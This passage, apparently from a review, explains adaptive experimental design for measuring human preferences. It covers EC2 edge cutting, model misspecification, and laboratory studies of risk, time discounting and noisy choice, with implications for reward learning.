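Golovin and colleagues designed a different score for such cases, called equivalence class edge cutting (EC2). It treats noise as a list of possible slips. Each theory becomes a group of hypotheses, one for every pattern of slips the noise model allows, and each hypothesis specifies a complete set of answers. The experiment only has to find the right group, not the right hypothesis within it.

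For example, one theory might predict the answers AAA to three questions and another might predict BBB. We know the person will slip exactly once, but not on which question. The first theory therefore has three noisy variants (BAA, ABA and AAB), and the second has three more (ABB, BAB and BBA). Each of the six variants has a probability of 1/6.

The computer draws nine edges, one between each pair of variants that belong to different theories. Each edge's weight is the product of the probabilities of the two variants it connects. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of those variants. The computer picks the question that will cut the most weight on average, and it stops when no edges remain, because all the surviving variants then belong to the same theory.

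Suppose the person answers A to the first question. Only ABA, AAB and ABB remain possible, so this answer cuts seven of the nine edges. If the second answer is also A, only AAB is left and the first theory is correct. If it is B, one edge remains, between ABA and ABB, and the third question cuts it. No edges connect variants of the same theory, so finding out where the slip occurred does not raise the score.

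Golovin and colleagues prove that EC2 needs, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely variant. The best strategy is generally too hard to compute. The factor is 4.6 for the six variants above and about 15 for 1,000 equally likely variants. It grows slowly, but the bound is loose for an experiment with 30 questions. The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, which means that a question's expected contribution never grows as answers accumulate. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (Ray, Golovin and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to save computing time through "lazy" evaluation. A question's old score is an upper limit on its new one, so the computer can skip any question whose old score is too low for it to be chosen.

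The guarantee takes the list of theories, the priors and the noise model as given. It also becomes less useful when people can make a mistake on any question, because the number of variants doubles with each question added. Chen and colleagues extend the method to this kind of noise by reducing an edge's weight when an answer is improbable, whereas EC2 can only cut the edge or leave it unchanged. Their guarantee covers two-option questions whose error rates don't depend on which hypothesis is true.

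How much the choice of score matters in practice is less clear. Golovin and colleagues simulated people who chose between gambles according to one of four economic theories, and compared a fast approximation of EC2 with other methods. When each theory's parameters were known, the approximation identified the right theory more often than information gain did, and information gain beat random questions. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did marginally better. Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, found that EC2 needed significantly fewer questions than information gain in later simulations. The researchers also used these designs with human participants, and those results are part of the laboratory evidence on risk and delay.

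### Running the loop while someone waits

The computer has to choose each question quickly because participants won't wait through a long calculation. In the length example, it has only two models and two answers to consider. But if the models have continuous parameters, it has to simulate many possible answers to each question and, for each answer, average over many possible parameter values. Halving the error of this straightforward method takes about eight times as much computation.

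*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) ran the loop online with 200 participants by using approximations. Its first experiment measured how much each person knew about a topic, using up to 15 trivia questions. The model has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational formula, with the person's ability and the question's difficulty, both unknown at the start, in place of the two rewards. After each answer, the software fitted a bell curve to its current estimate of every ability and difficulty, then used a similar approximation to estimate each question's expected information gain. It stopped asking when no question was expected to yield more than about 0.06 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer.

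The software took less than two seconds to deliver each question. Participants answered 9.9 questions on average. The first few people got nearly all 15 because the software was still estimating how hard each question was, and later participants got fewer. To see what the shorter test missed, Gautheron and colleagues simulated the procedure on an existing dataset in which everyone had answered every question. The procedure used 37% fewer questions and kept 96% of the information about people's abilities, more than the same number of randomly chosen questions did. The study measured knowledge with a simple model. Measuring preferences may require more complicated models, but the calculations are of the same kind.

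For models too slow even for these approximations, researchers can do the computation in advance, an approach called amortised design. Gautheron and colleagues describe one version, deep adaptive design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains a neural network to take the questions and answers so far and output the next question. In training, the computer simulates a person using one of the candidate models, runs a whole experiment using the network's questions, measures the total information gained, and adjusts the network to gain more next time. After many simulated experiments, the network can choose a question for a real participant almost instantly.

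A network trained on whole experiments is also not limited to looking one question ahead, so it could learn to ask two questions that are useful only together. The training method relies on making small adjustments to the questions, which is awkward when they come from a fixed list, but Li and colleagues have since developed a version for that case. The network learns only from people simulated by the candidate models, so a researcher who changes the models has to train it again. Its training also does not prepare it for a person whom none of the models describes.

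### When every candidate is wrong

An adaptive experiment uses its candidate models both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. If all the models are wrong, both steps become less reliable. The experiment also concentrates on questions for which the models predict different answers, so it may never include the questions that would show they are all wrong.

For example, the top question in the table of scores makes B longer by twice the original difference, on the assumption that doubling the difference doubles its effect. But the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study may have noticed only which document was longer. For such a rater, the longer document gains 1.5 points whatever the size of the difference, so the chance of choosing A in the last row is 27%, compared with 8% under the quality-plus-length account and 88% under the quality-only account.

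After 100 such questions, 27 of them answered with A, the odds favour quality-plus-length by a factor of more than 10^36. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, and a prediction of 8% is much closer to the observed 27% than a prediction of 88%. If we then estimate the length effect from these answers, keeping the quality gap at 0.5, we get 0.75 points for the original difference instead of the true 1.5, and more questions of the same kind would make us more confident in that wrong estimate. With it, the model predicts that the rater will pick A 44% of the time when the lengths are swapped, while the true figure is 27%.

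Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured this effect in simulated choices about money. Simulated people could accept or refuse each of 200 gambles, which had one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its true probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, adaptive questions led to accurate predictions faster than random ones. In other simulations, they followed cumulative prospect theory, which gives extra weight to losses and describes real choices better. Adaptive questions then led to systematically worse predictions about the full set of gambles than random questions did. The gap was generally larger when the assumed theory was further from the one the simulated people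 followed.

That simulation concerned estimation within one wrong model. Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) studied discrimination between models in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*. They simulated data from four established models of human cognition and fitted a simple statistical model to each dataset. One strategy tested the conditions where two versions of the statistical model disagreed most. It produced larger prediction errors than random testing in all four domains, by 39% in a categorisation task but about 1% in choices between gambles. A strategy that looked for conditions where the fitted model would fail did better than random testing for gambles, by about 2%, and worse in the other three domains. Neither strategy used expected information gain, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow sampling than against expected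 information gain.

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman found a similar pattern when they simulated communities of scientists in *Against theory-motivated experimentation* (2026). The scientists who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. The others collected a narrower set of data and seldom met a result that challenged them. Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress" in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, but she thinks it is too early for human scientists to give up designed experiments. Simulated scientists can run any experiment, and they don't have a century of psychology to help them list candidate experiments.

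### Remedies

A simple safeguard is to add a candidate model that chooses at random, giving each answer a 50% chance. If a supposedly good model predicts worse than this one, something is wrong with the list of candidates. In the example above, the random-choice model makes the 100 answers about 430 times more probable than quality-plus-length does. Random choice isn't the right model either, since a rater who picks A 27 times out of 100 is clearly not guessing, but the comparison shows that the researcher should re-examine the list. This check catches only bad failures. If the rater had picked A 20 times, quality-plus-length would have easily beaten random choice, even though it predicted 8.

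Sloman and colleagues suggest a related precaution, assuming that people's choices are noisier than they seem. In one set of simulations with a misspecified model, raising the assumed noise tenfold made the disadvantage of adaptive questions disappear. When they repeated the test with questions chosen under the original noise level, the improvement was almost the same. So almost all of the benefit came from drawing more cautious conclusions from the answers rather than from asking better questions. The drawback is that researchers learn less from each answer, which gives up some of the efficiency of adaptive questions.

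Another remedy is to draw some of the questions at random from the situations in which the researcher will eventually use the model. In the length example, these would include ordinary pairs as well as pairs with doubled differences, and the rater's answers would soon show that doubling has no effect. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) builds this idea into the score, and also favors questions whose answers will push against the model's mistake. Suppose that the best version of a wrong model still overshoots the true value by 1. If limited data push the fitted model up by another 0.5, the squared error is 1.5², or 2.25, but if they push it down by 0.5, the squared error is only 0.25. In the paper's tests, a score that combined this preference with information gain and representative sampling did better than information gain alone, representative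 sampling alone, or the two together. However, the researcher doesn't know which way the model is wrong and has to estimate it.

Random questions also allow a fair test of the model's predictions. Gautheron and colleagues recorded the predicted chance of a correct answer before each question and, halfway through the experiment, compared these predictions with the actual results. Among questions with a predicted chance of about 20%, people should get about 20% right. The predictions matched the results well, although success rates were slightly more extreme than predicted, which suggested that some questions separated strong from weak participants more sharply than the model allowed. This check covers only the questions selected for the experiment. Researchers can extend it to other questions by asking some at random and leaving those answers out when they fit the model. In the length example,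 a model fitted to the doubled differences would fail this test because it predicts 44% and the observed rate is 27%.

A failed check doesn't show what should replace the model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes the updating rule used to choose questions and learn from the answers, so that conclusions depend less on the model being exactly right. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, calls it natural to enlarge the model until it can describe the data more closely. For the rater, that means adding a third account in which only the direction of the length difference matters. This account predicts 27% for the doubled difference and the old one predicts 8%, so the loop again has two models to tell apart and a question that can do so.

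## Adaptive laboratory experiments on risk and delay

In most adaptive experiments on preferences, people choose between gambles, or between a small payment soon and a larger one later. Economists and psychologists have precise theories of both kinds of choice, so a computer can calculate each theory's predictions for thousands of possible questions. Many of these theories describe departures from rational choice, so the experiments also test whether a few dozen answers are enough to find the right model for one person.

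### How theories of risky choice differ

Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin, winning $20 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The average result is a gain of $5, so a person who cares only about expected value would accept the bet.

Expected utility theory assumes that a person assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. It allows an extra dollar to matter less the more money the person already has. Economists often use a version called constant relative risk aversion, in which one parameter sets how fast the value of an extra dollar declines. If utility is the logarithm of the person's total money and they start with $20, they are indifferent between taking and refusing the coin bet, because doubling the $20 would raise their utility by as much as halving it would lower it. If the value of an extra dollar declines any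 faster, they refuse.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, offers another explanation for a refusal. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and losses count for more. They also replace each probability with a decision weight. Ray used this form:

- Value of gaining x dollars = x^ρ
- Value of losing x dollars = −λ × x^ρ
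- Weight of probability p = exp(−(ln(1/p))^α)

Lambda (λ) measures loss aversion. If it is 2, losing $10 hurts twice as much as gaining $10 pleases. When rho (ρ) is below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before. When alpha (α) is below 1, the weights differ from the actual probabilities. One group of Ray's participants averaged 0.88 for rho, 2.22 for lambda and 0.77 for alpha. For a person with those values, the $20 gain is worth 14.0 and the $10 loss −16.8. Each has a weight of 0.47, so the bet is worth about −1.4 and the person refuses it.

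The same person treats a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and a 99% chance as if it were 97%. They overweight chances below 37% and underweight chances above it. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports a similar crossover point, about 35%, for earlier experiments. Weights like these could explain why someone buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

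Because the weights need not add up to 1, the original theory sometimes predicts that people will choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative. Tversky and Kahneman removed this flaw in 1992 with cumulative prospect theory, which ranks the outcomes before weighting them. The best gain gets the weight of its own probability. The second-best gain gets the weight of the two probabilities combined, minus the best gain's weight.

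Strong risk aversion and prospect theory can both explain why someone refuses the coin bet, so an experimenter needs to ask other questions to find out which describes that person.

### Telling similar weighting curves apart

Economists have proposed several formulas for the decision weights, and their curves look much alike. Researchers used adaptive questions to compare five candidates: expected utility, which leaves probabilities undistorted; Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve; the one- and two-parameter versions of Drazen Prelec's curve; and a two-parameter curve called linear-in-log-odds.

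Every question offered two gambles over the same three prizes, so the gambles differed only in how likely each prize was. Because the prizes were fixed, the model needs only one number to describe the participant's feelings about money, which is how much they value the middle prize on a scale from the worst prize to the best.

Few of the possible questions could distinguish between similar curves. With probabilities in steps of 5 percentage points, there were 5,940 pairs of gambles, and two of the curves predicted different choices in only 201 of them, or 3.4%. On average, about one in 30 randomly chosen pairs would be useful. In simulations, the adaptive procedure found the useful pairs and identified the correct curve.

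No single model fitted every human participant best, though the two-parameter Prelec curve and linear-in-log-odds did so most often. For two participants, expected utility had the highest probability even though a more complicated model fitted their choices more closely. This happened because averaging over parameter values penalizes a flexible model for every setting that predicts badly. The researchers also added the safeguard described earlier, a model that chooses at random. It changed the result for only one participant, for whom random choice had a probability of 47%. That person may have misunderstood the instructions or stopped paying attention.

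One simulation shows why the list of candidates has to be complete before the questions begin. The simulated person followed the Tversky-Kahneman curve but made the wrong choice a quarter of the time. The software chose 30 questions to distinguish that curve from expected utility, and it succeeded. The researchers then used the same 30 answers to compare all five candidates, each with a starting probability of 20%. The true curve's probability rose to only 29%. The answers still supported it over expected utility as strongly as before, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to the other three curves. The researchers could tell from the answers that the person distorted probabilities, but could tell little about how.

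A reward learner that reuses old answers has the same problem. If an earlier experimenter chose the questions to settle a narrower dispute, the answers may be little help in testing an error model that someone proposes later.

### Six theories and thirty choices

Ray's experiment compared theories that differ more fundamentally. Simulations in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* had already suggested that adaptive questions could separate expected utility from both forms of prospect theory. Ray included those two forms, expected value, expected utility with constant relative risk aversion, and two "moments" models, which are common in finance and biology. In moments models, people like a high average and a small chance of a very large gain, and dislike widely spread outcomes. One of these models rescales the spread and skew so that they don't grow out of proportion when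 the stakes rise.

Each gamble had one possible loss ($5, $10 or $20), a possible gain of $5, and a larger possible gain ($10, $20 or $50). Varying the amounts and probabilities produced 31,626 possible questions. The software used the edge-cutting score to choose 30 questions for each of 57 participants. Participants started with $20, and one of their choices, picked at random, was played for real money.

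Before running the experiment, Ray simulated people who followed each theory to see how often the method would identify that theory. The table shows the simulation results after 50 questions alongside the final classifications of the real participants.

| Theory | Simulated people identified correctly | Most common mistake | Real people classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 96% | Moments (3%) | 17 |
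| Constant relative risk aversion | 100% | None | 0 |
| Original prospect theory | 73% | Cumulative prospect theory (22%) | 14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 57% | Original prospect theory (41%) | 11 |
| Moments | 53% | Expected value (40%) | 9 |
| Rescaled moments | 96% | Several, about 1% each | 6 |

The two forms of prospect theory together account for 25 people, or 44%, the largest group. The method often confuses one form with the other but rarely confuses either with anything else, so the combined figure is more reliable than the split between them. In a later paper on the same method, Ray and colleagues describe most participants as following either expected value or one of the two forms of prospect theory.

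We can't be 96% sure that each of the 17 people in the expected value group belongs there. The 96% is the chance that a true expected value type gets the right label, but people of other types sometimes get that label too. If all six types were equally common, about 69% of the people labelled "expected value" would be that type, and nearly all the rest would follow the moments model. A person who follows the moments model but cares very little about spread or skew makes almost the same choices as someone who cares only about the average.

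Constant relative risk aversion was not the best-fitting model for any participant, although economists use it more than any other model in such experiments. Ray suggests that earlier experiments favored it because they left out losses and very small probabilities. Without these, someone whose choices follow prospect theory may look like an ordinary risk-averse person. An error model that works well on one set of questions can therefore fail on a wider set.

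The result also depends on decisions Ray made before the first question. Published estimates for the moments models were scarce, so Ray set their parameters by fitting them to simulated choices from prospect theory. Ray acknowledges that this made the theories harder to tell apart. Harrison and Swarthout doubt the leading candidate, cumulative prospect theory. They argue that it explained their data much less well than anyone who takes the theory seriously should expect.

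Ray's procedure assumed that people make mistakes at a constant rate, whatever the question. Ray repeated the simulations with Boltzmann-rational simulated people, who make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and found no significant change in accuracy. This suggests that the procedure can tolerate one kind of wrong assumption about errors. But if a participant followed a theory other than the six on the list, the procedure would count whatever those six couldn't explain as noise.

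### Can people game adaptive questions?

Participants who know that their answers affect later questions have a reason to lie. They might choose a gamble they dislike to be offered better ones later. If many did this, the experiment would measure their strategies instead of their preferences.

Ray argues that lying profitably is too hard. Every participant's first question was a choice between a gamble that would lose $8 on average and one that would lose about $7. Even someone who knows the algorithm would find it hard to tell which answer would lead to better offers. To calculate the most that anyone could gain from lying, Ray imagined a participant who could foresee all 1,024 sequences of answers to ten questions. If that participant cared only about expected value, perfect foresight would raise their earnings by 8%.

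Ray also gave 27 participants ordinary instructions and told another 30 that the questions would adapt to their answers, which they could in theory exploit. The informed group earned slightly less on average ($9.00, compared with $9.44). Most said they hadn't tried to manipulate the questions, and the few who had tried found no method that worked. The groups' response times were also similar, although Ray expected manipulators to be slow at first while they worked out what to do.

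The comparison of earnings is weak evidence. Individual earnings varied so much that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about $5 or more, and an 8% gain would be worth about 75 cents. The calculation and participants' own reports are more convincing.

Telling participants about the algorithm may also have led some of them to maximize expected value. More people in the informed group were classified as expected value types, and some said that knowing about the algorithm had led them to maximize their average winnings. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, though, telling people how the system learns can change the choices it learns from.

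Ray suggests drawing the question that counts for money from the full list of possible questions, including those the participant never sees. Participants would then gain nothing by lying to get better questions. But they would also have less reason to answer carefully, because any particular answer would be very unlikely to affect their payment.

### Waiting for money

The classical theory of choices over time is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each further day of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, the loss is steep at first and then slows:

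V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount of money, D is the delay, and V is its present value to the person. The discount rate, k, is higher for more impatient people. If k is 0.01 per day, $800 in 100 days is worth $400 now.

The two theories predict different choices when both payments are delayed by the same extra time. Offered $400 now or $800 in 150 days, the hyperbolic discounter with k at 0.01 takes the $400, because the later payment is worth only $320 to them now. If we add 300 days to both delays, the $400 is worth $100 and the $800 about $145, so they prefer to wait for the $800. Once the 300 days have passed, they will switch back to the $400. An exponential discounter never switches, because adding the same delay to both payments shrinks their values by the same proportion.

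Other models discount delayed payments differently. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting takes a fixed proportion off every payment that isn't immediate and then discounts exponentially. Fixed-cost discounting takes off a fixed amount instead. Generalized hyperbolic discounting adds a second parameter that controls the shape of the hyperbolic curve.

Ray compared these five models using the choices of 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Most students were classified as generalized hyperbolic discounters, and the next largest group as exponential discounters. There was little support for simple hyperbolic discounting or for either model that adds a penalty for any delay. In *On the functional form of temporal discounting*, Cavagnaro tested six popular models in an adaptive experiment and found that none could describe the full range of behavior across participants.

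This is a problem for a reward learner that applies one discounting formula to everybody. Skalse and Abate proved that even a slight error in the discount factor can make the inferred rewards badly wrong in the worst case, and here the formula itself is wrong for some people. A learner could keep several formulas and use each person's answers to choose between them, but it would have to ask each person more questions.

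Adaptive experiments can also use questions other than choices between two payments. Imai and Camerer (2016) asked participants to divide money between an earlier and a later date, and chose each new division problem based on each participant's previous answers. In simulations and online experiments, this method measured time preferences better than the fixed sets of questions researchers usually use.

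### How repeatable the measurements are

In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) measured the same people's impatience repeatedly with two methods to test whether the results were consistent. Both methods used hypothetical choices between a smaller amount now and $800 later.

The older staircase method began with a choice between $400 now and $800 after a delay. If the participant took the $400, the next immediate offer was $200. If they chose to wait, it was $600. Each change was half the size of the previous one, so the offers approached the amount that the participant found as attractive as the delayed $800. Participants made six choices at each of seven delays, for a total of 42. The adaptive method also asked 42 questions, but it could change both the immediate amount and the delay, and it chose the combination expected to give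 the most information about the participant's discounting rate and choice consistency.

Ahn and colleagues tested 58 students on two visits about a month apart, with two sessions of each method per visit. They measured agreement between sessions on a scale where 1 means identical results.

| | Adaptive, first visit | Adaptive, second visit | Staircase, first visit | Staircase, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
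| Agreement between sessions on one visit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Questions needed to reach 0.9 | 7 | 6 | Not reached in 42 | 39 |
| Remaining uncertainty about log k (standard deviation) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

On the first visit, the adaptive method typically estimated a student's discounting rate to within a factor of about 1.13, compared with 1.5 for the staircase. In 35 patients receiving treatment for addiction, the adaptive method reached 0.9 agreement after 11 questions and the staircase after 27. The adaptive method also reached 0.9 after 11 questions with 808 online workers, although their individual estimates were much less precise than the students'. Ahn and colleagues also compared the students' results across the month. Agreement settled at about 0.8 within ten questions with the adaptive method, but was lower and more erratic with the staircase.

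We should expect some of the high agreement within a visit because of the design. For people who answered consistently, the software soon settled on a small group of questions and repeated them, often using the same ones in both sessions. Someone who answers nearly identical questions the same way both times will get the same score, even if the hyperbolic formula describes them badly. Ahn and colleagues added some easy questions because the most informative ones tend to be difficult, and a long run of difficult questions can tire or frustrate people.

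Agreement between different sets of questions is a harder test than agreement between repeated sessions. Among the students, the discounting rates from the two methods correlated at between 0.73 and 0.90. Ahn and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to noise in the staircase, but the staircase gave similar results when repeated. If both methods measured the same quantity and differed only in random error, the agreement between repeated sessions implies that they should correlate at about 0.93 to 0.96. The shortfall suggests that the choice of questions also affects how patient a person appears. A discounting rate measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the same person's choices in another, even if it is highly repeatable.

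The experiment also measured the rationality coefficient, beta, because Ahn and colleagues used the Boltzmann-rational formula to turn the values of the two payments into choice probabilities. With the staircase, the estimates of impatience and beta had a correlation of at least 0.47 among the students, so an analyst could easily mistake some of one for the other. With adaptive questions, no correlation among the students or patients exceeded 0.25, and nearly all were too weak to distinguish from zero. The adaptive questions thus helped to separate impatience from noise in people's choices, within a model that has only those two parts.

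Beta was much less repeatable than the discounting rate, and Ahn and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. Part of the reason may be that the best questions for measuring impatience offer two payments that the person values about equally. When the values are exactly equal, the chance of choosing either is 50% whatever beta is, so the answer contains no information about beta. People may also be more careful in one session than in another. In either case, a reward learner could go wrong by measuring someone's beta once and relying on it afterwards.

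Ahn and colleagues excluded 71 of the 808 online workers (9%) because their estimates were unusually uncertain, which suggested they had made highly inconsistent choices. This exclusion is reasonable when the aim is to compare two measuring methods. But a system that has to serve everyone can't exclude the people whose choices are hardest to explain, so its results will probably be less reliable.

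### Caution, impatience and error

Lambda measures how strongly losses affect a person's choices, but an AI system choosing for that person also needs to know whether losses should affect them that strongly. Suppose an adaptive experiment has established beyond doubt that someone follows prospect theory with a lambda of 2.22, and the system must decide whether to accept the coin bet for them. If the dread of losing is part of what they care about, the system should refuse. If it is a passing reaction they would rather not have, the system should accept, which gains them $5 on average.

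Evidence from outside the laboratory may shift our opinion on whether loss aversion is a mistake, without settling the question. Ray looked for loss aversion in sales records from a large online retailer. When a discount ends, the return to full price should feel like a loss, so loss-averse customers should switch to a close substitute more than ordinary price sensitivity would explain. Ray found this pattern, and it was weaker among experienced customers, as we would expect if loss aversion were a mistake that people learn to correct. But experienced customers may have been less loss-averse from the start, or may have grown used to such losses.

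Probability weighting looks more like an error, because the experimenter states the true probabilities and the participant acts as though they were different. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) traces the distortion to noise in how people represent probabilities. Yet someone who pays more than the expected value for a 1% chance of $50 may know the odds and enjoy hoping for the prize.

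Konstantinidis (2023) calls exponential discounting the "canonical and rational" model of choice over time. The model is considered rational because its choices are consistent, but a consistent person can still be extremely impatient. Someone who discounts by 10% a day never reverses a preference, but values $800 in a month at only $34. Calling this person rational and a hyperbolic discounter irrational relies on the normative assumption that consistency is what matters.

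Choices about money may also be a poor measure of how someone values the future. *Measuring Time Preferences* explains that the classical theory is about delayed utility, and that experimenters offered money because they had no way to hand out utility. A person who takes $400 today instead of $800 next year may be impatient, or may need the money now to pay rent.

Even the shape of the discounting curve has more than one explanation. Ray proved that people who discount at a constant rate can appear to discount hyperbolically if their sense of time is uneven in a particular way. For a simpler example with a fixed distortion, suppose a delay of D days feels as long as ln(1 + kD), so that with k at 0.01, 300 days feels only twice as long as 100. If the person discounts exponentially over this felt time, at a rate of 1, a payment of A is worth A × exp(−ln(1 + kD)), which equals A / (1 + kD).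 This is the hyperbolic formula, so choices between dated payments cannot distinguish a person with this distorted sense of time from one who truly discounts hyperbolically. Asking people how long each delay feels would provide a different kind of evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether the system should count calendar days or felt days.

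## Experiments that separate random error from systematic bias

Most of the adaptive experiments on risk and delay treated whatever their theories could not explain as noise. This is harmless only if noise doesn't shift the average answer, and it often does. If a set of questions leaves more room for mistakes in one direction than in the other, random mistakes shift the average in that direction, and the shift looks like a preference.

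### Slips that look like caution

Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble in each row of a list. In one Danish experiment, the safer gamble was always a coin toss for 30 or 50 crowns. The riskier gamble paid either 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the tenth. People usually take the safer gamble at first and switch once the larger prize is big enough, so researchers use the number of safe choices to measure caution.

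Someone who cares only about average winnings should make two safe choices, because the safer gamble is worth 40 crowns on average and the riskier one first exceeds that in the third row, where it is worth 42.5. Suppose this person loses concentration in one row out of five and picks at random. They then take the safer gamble 90% of the time in the first two rows and 10% of the time in the other eight, for an average of 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6 safe choices. A researcher who only counted safe choices would conclude that this person dislikes risk.

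Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that slips of this kind explained the common finding that people with lower scores on intelligence tests are more averse to risk. They gave the list to a random sample of Danish adults, who also solved up to 20 pattern puzzles. A year later they gave many of the same people a second list, on which the sensible switching point came further down. A person who has the average risk aversion they estimated and never slips makes three safe choices on the first list and six on the second. Slips push both numbers towards the middle, so they increase safe choices on the first list and reduce them on the second.

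| | Early-switching list | Late-switching list |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices without slips | 3 | 6 |
| Average with a random pick in one row out of five | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Participants analysed | 1,756 | 1,142 |
| Correlation between puzzle score and safe choices | −0.07 | +0.11 |

People with high scores looked less cautious than others on one list and more cautious on the other. Both correlations are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance. The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who switched at least once on each list. A real link between intelligence and risk aversion would not change direction with the layout of the questions.

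Andersson and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to both lists together. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, higher scores seemed to go with lower risk aversion. When they let noise vary with the score, that link halved and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while higher scores clearly went with less noise. Other links held under both assumptions. For example, more agreeable people were more risk-averse. Older participants were noisier, and they appeared less risk-averse than younger ones only when the model allowed for this.

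The pair of lists separated slips from tastes because slips shifted the results in opposite directions on the two lists, while the participants' tastes stayed the same. The pair can't show that the slips were random. Some people may like to switch near the middle of any list, and that rule of thumb would shift the counts in the same way as random slips. Both explanations change what an adviser should do. People with low scores are less likely to own shares. If they really disliked risk, encouraging them to invest would go against their wishes, whereas if they are making mistakes, clearer information might help them.

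Preferences themselves can also be noisy. Suppose someone always discounts exponentially, but their daily discount rate varies between occasions, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Their average valuation of a payment A after D days is then exactly A / (1 + kD), the hyperbolic formula. At long delays, nearly all of this average comes from the occasions when they feel patient, so it falls more slowly than any single exponential curve would. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, similarly show that when people choose between gambles, random variation in their preferences, combined with random variation in their responses, can make someone who maximises expected value look consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking. It can also make someone who follows expected utility theory appear to distort probabilities.

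### A classic violation under suspicion

The common ratio effect is some of the best-known evidence against expected utility theory. When people choose between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, many take the certain 16. When both chances are divided by four, to a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21, many of the same people choose the 21. This switch violates expected utility theory, because dividing both chances by four divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their order unchanged. Prospect theory allows the switch, and the average values quoted earlier for one group of Ray's participants produce it.

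Ordinary noise also produces the common ratio pattern. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with beta at 1 follows expected utility theory and values the certain 16 francs at 2 points more than the gamble. They choose the 16 francs 88% of the time. In the scaled-down pair the gap is only 0.5 points, so they choose the safer option 62% of the time. If the two choices are independent, this person shows the common ratio pattern 33% of the time and its reverse only 7% of the time, even though their preferences don't change.

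*How common is the common-ratio effect?* re-examined 143 experimental designs and found the effect in 59% of them and the reverse effect in 10.5%. The noise argument makes it unclear how many of those results reflect people's preferences. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to settle this by asking for valuations instead of choices. A participant might state what certain amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then what amount would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 16% chance of $30. Expected utility theory requires the same answer to both questions. A person with a true common ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second.

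The advantage of this method is that noise affects valuations differently from choices. Extra noise in choices always moves the percentages towards 50%, whereas noise in valuations makes some answers too high and others too low, which leaves the typical answer unchanged if the errors are balanced.

The experiment had 900 online participants and 15 combinations of probabilities. Prospect theory, with parameters estimated from the participants' own valuations of ordinary gambles, predicted that the scaled-down answers would be $3 to $9 higher. The observed differences ranged from $2.05 lower to $1.00 higher, and the scaled-down answers were lower for 12 of the 15 combinations. McGranaghan and colleagues concluded that people have no systematic common ratio preference.

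These participants also made ordinary choices. One group of 74 chose between $22 for certain and a 90% chance of $30, and then between a 40% chance of $22 and a 36% chance of $30. The safer option was chosen by 69% in the first case and 50% in the second, which a conventional analysis would report as a common ratio effect. Yet this group's valuations had moved slightly in the opposite direction. We would also expect this drop if people had become less sure which option they preferred but their underlying preferences had stayed the same.

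The conclusion is less secure for the kind of question that made the effect famous, where the larger prize is likely and both chances are then cut sharply. When the larger prize had an 80% chance and both chances were divided by five, 140 participants gave valuations in line with the effect and 104 gave the reverse. In another version, participants named the larger prize instead of the smaller amount, and the split was 174 to 79. The effect seems to persist for questions like these and to disappear or reverse for others.

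### Where the noise enters

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that the noise argument assumes a particular kind of noise, a random amount added to the value of each gamble. Suppose a person's taste for money varies from day to day, but each day they follow expected utility theory perfectly given that day's taste. If they prefer the certain 16 francs on 88% of days, they also prefer the safer scaled-down option on 88% of days. This kind of noise can't produce a common ratio effect, so a difference between the two percentages would be evidence against expected utility theory.

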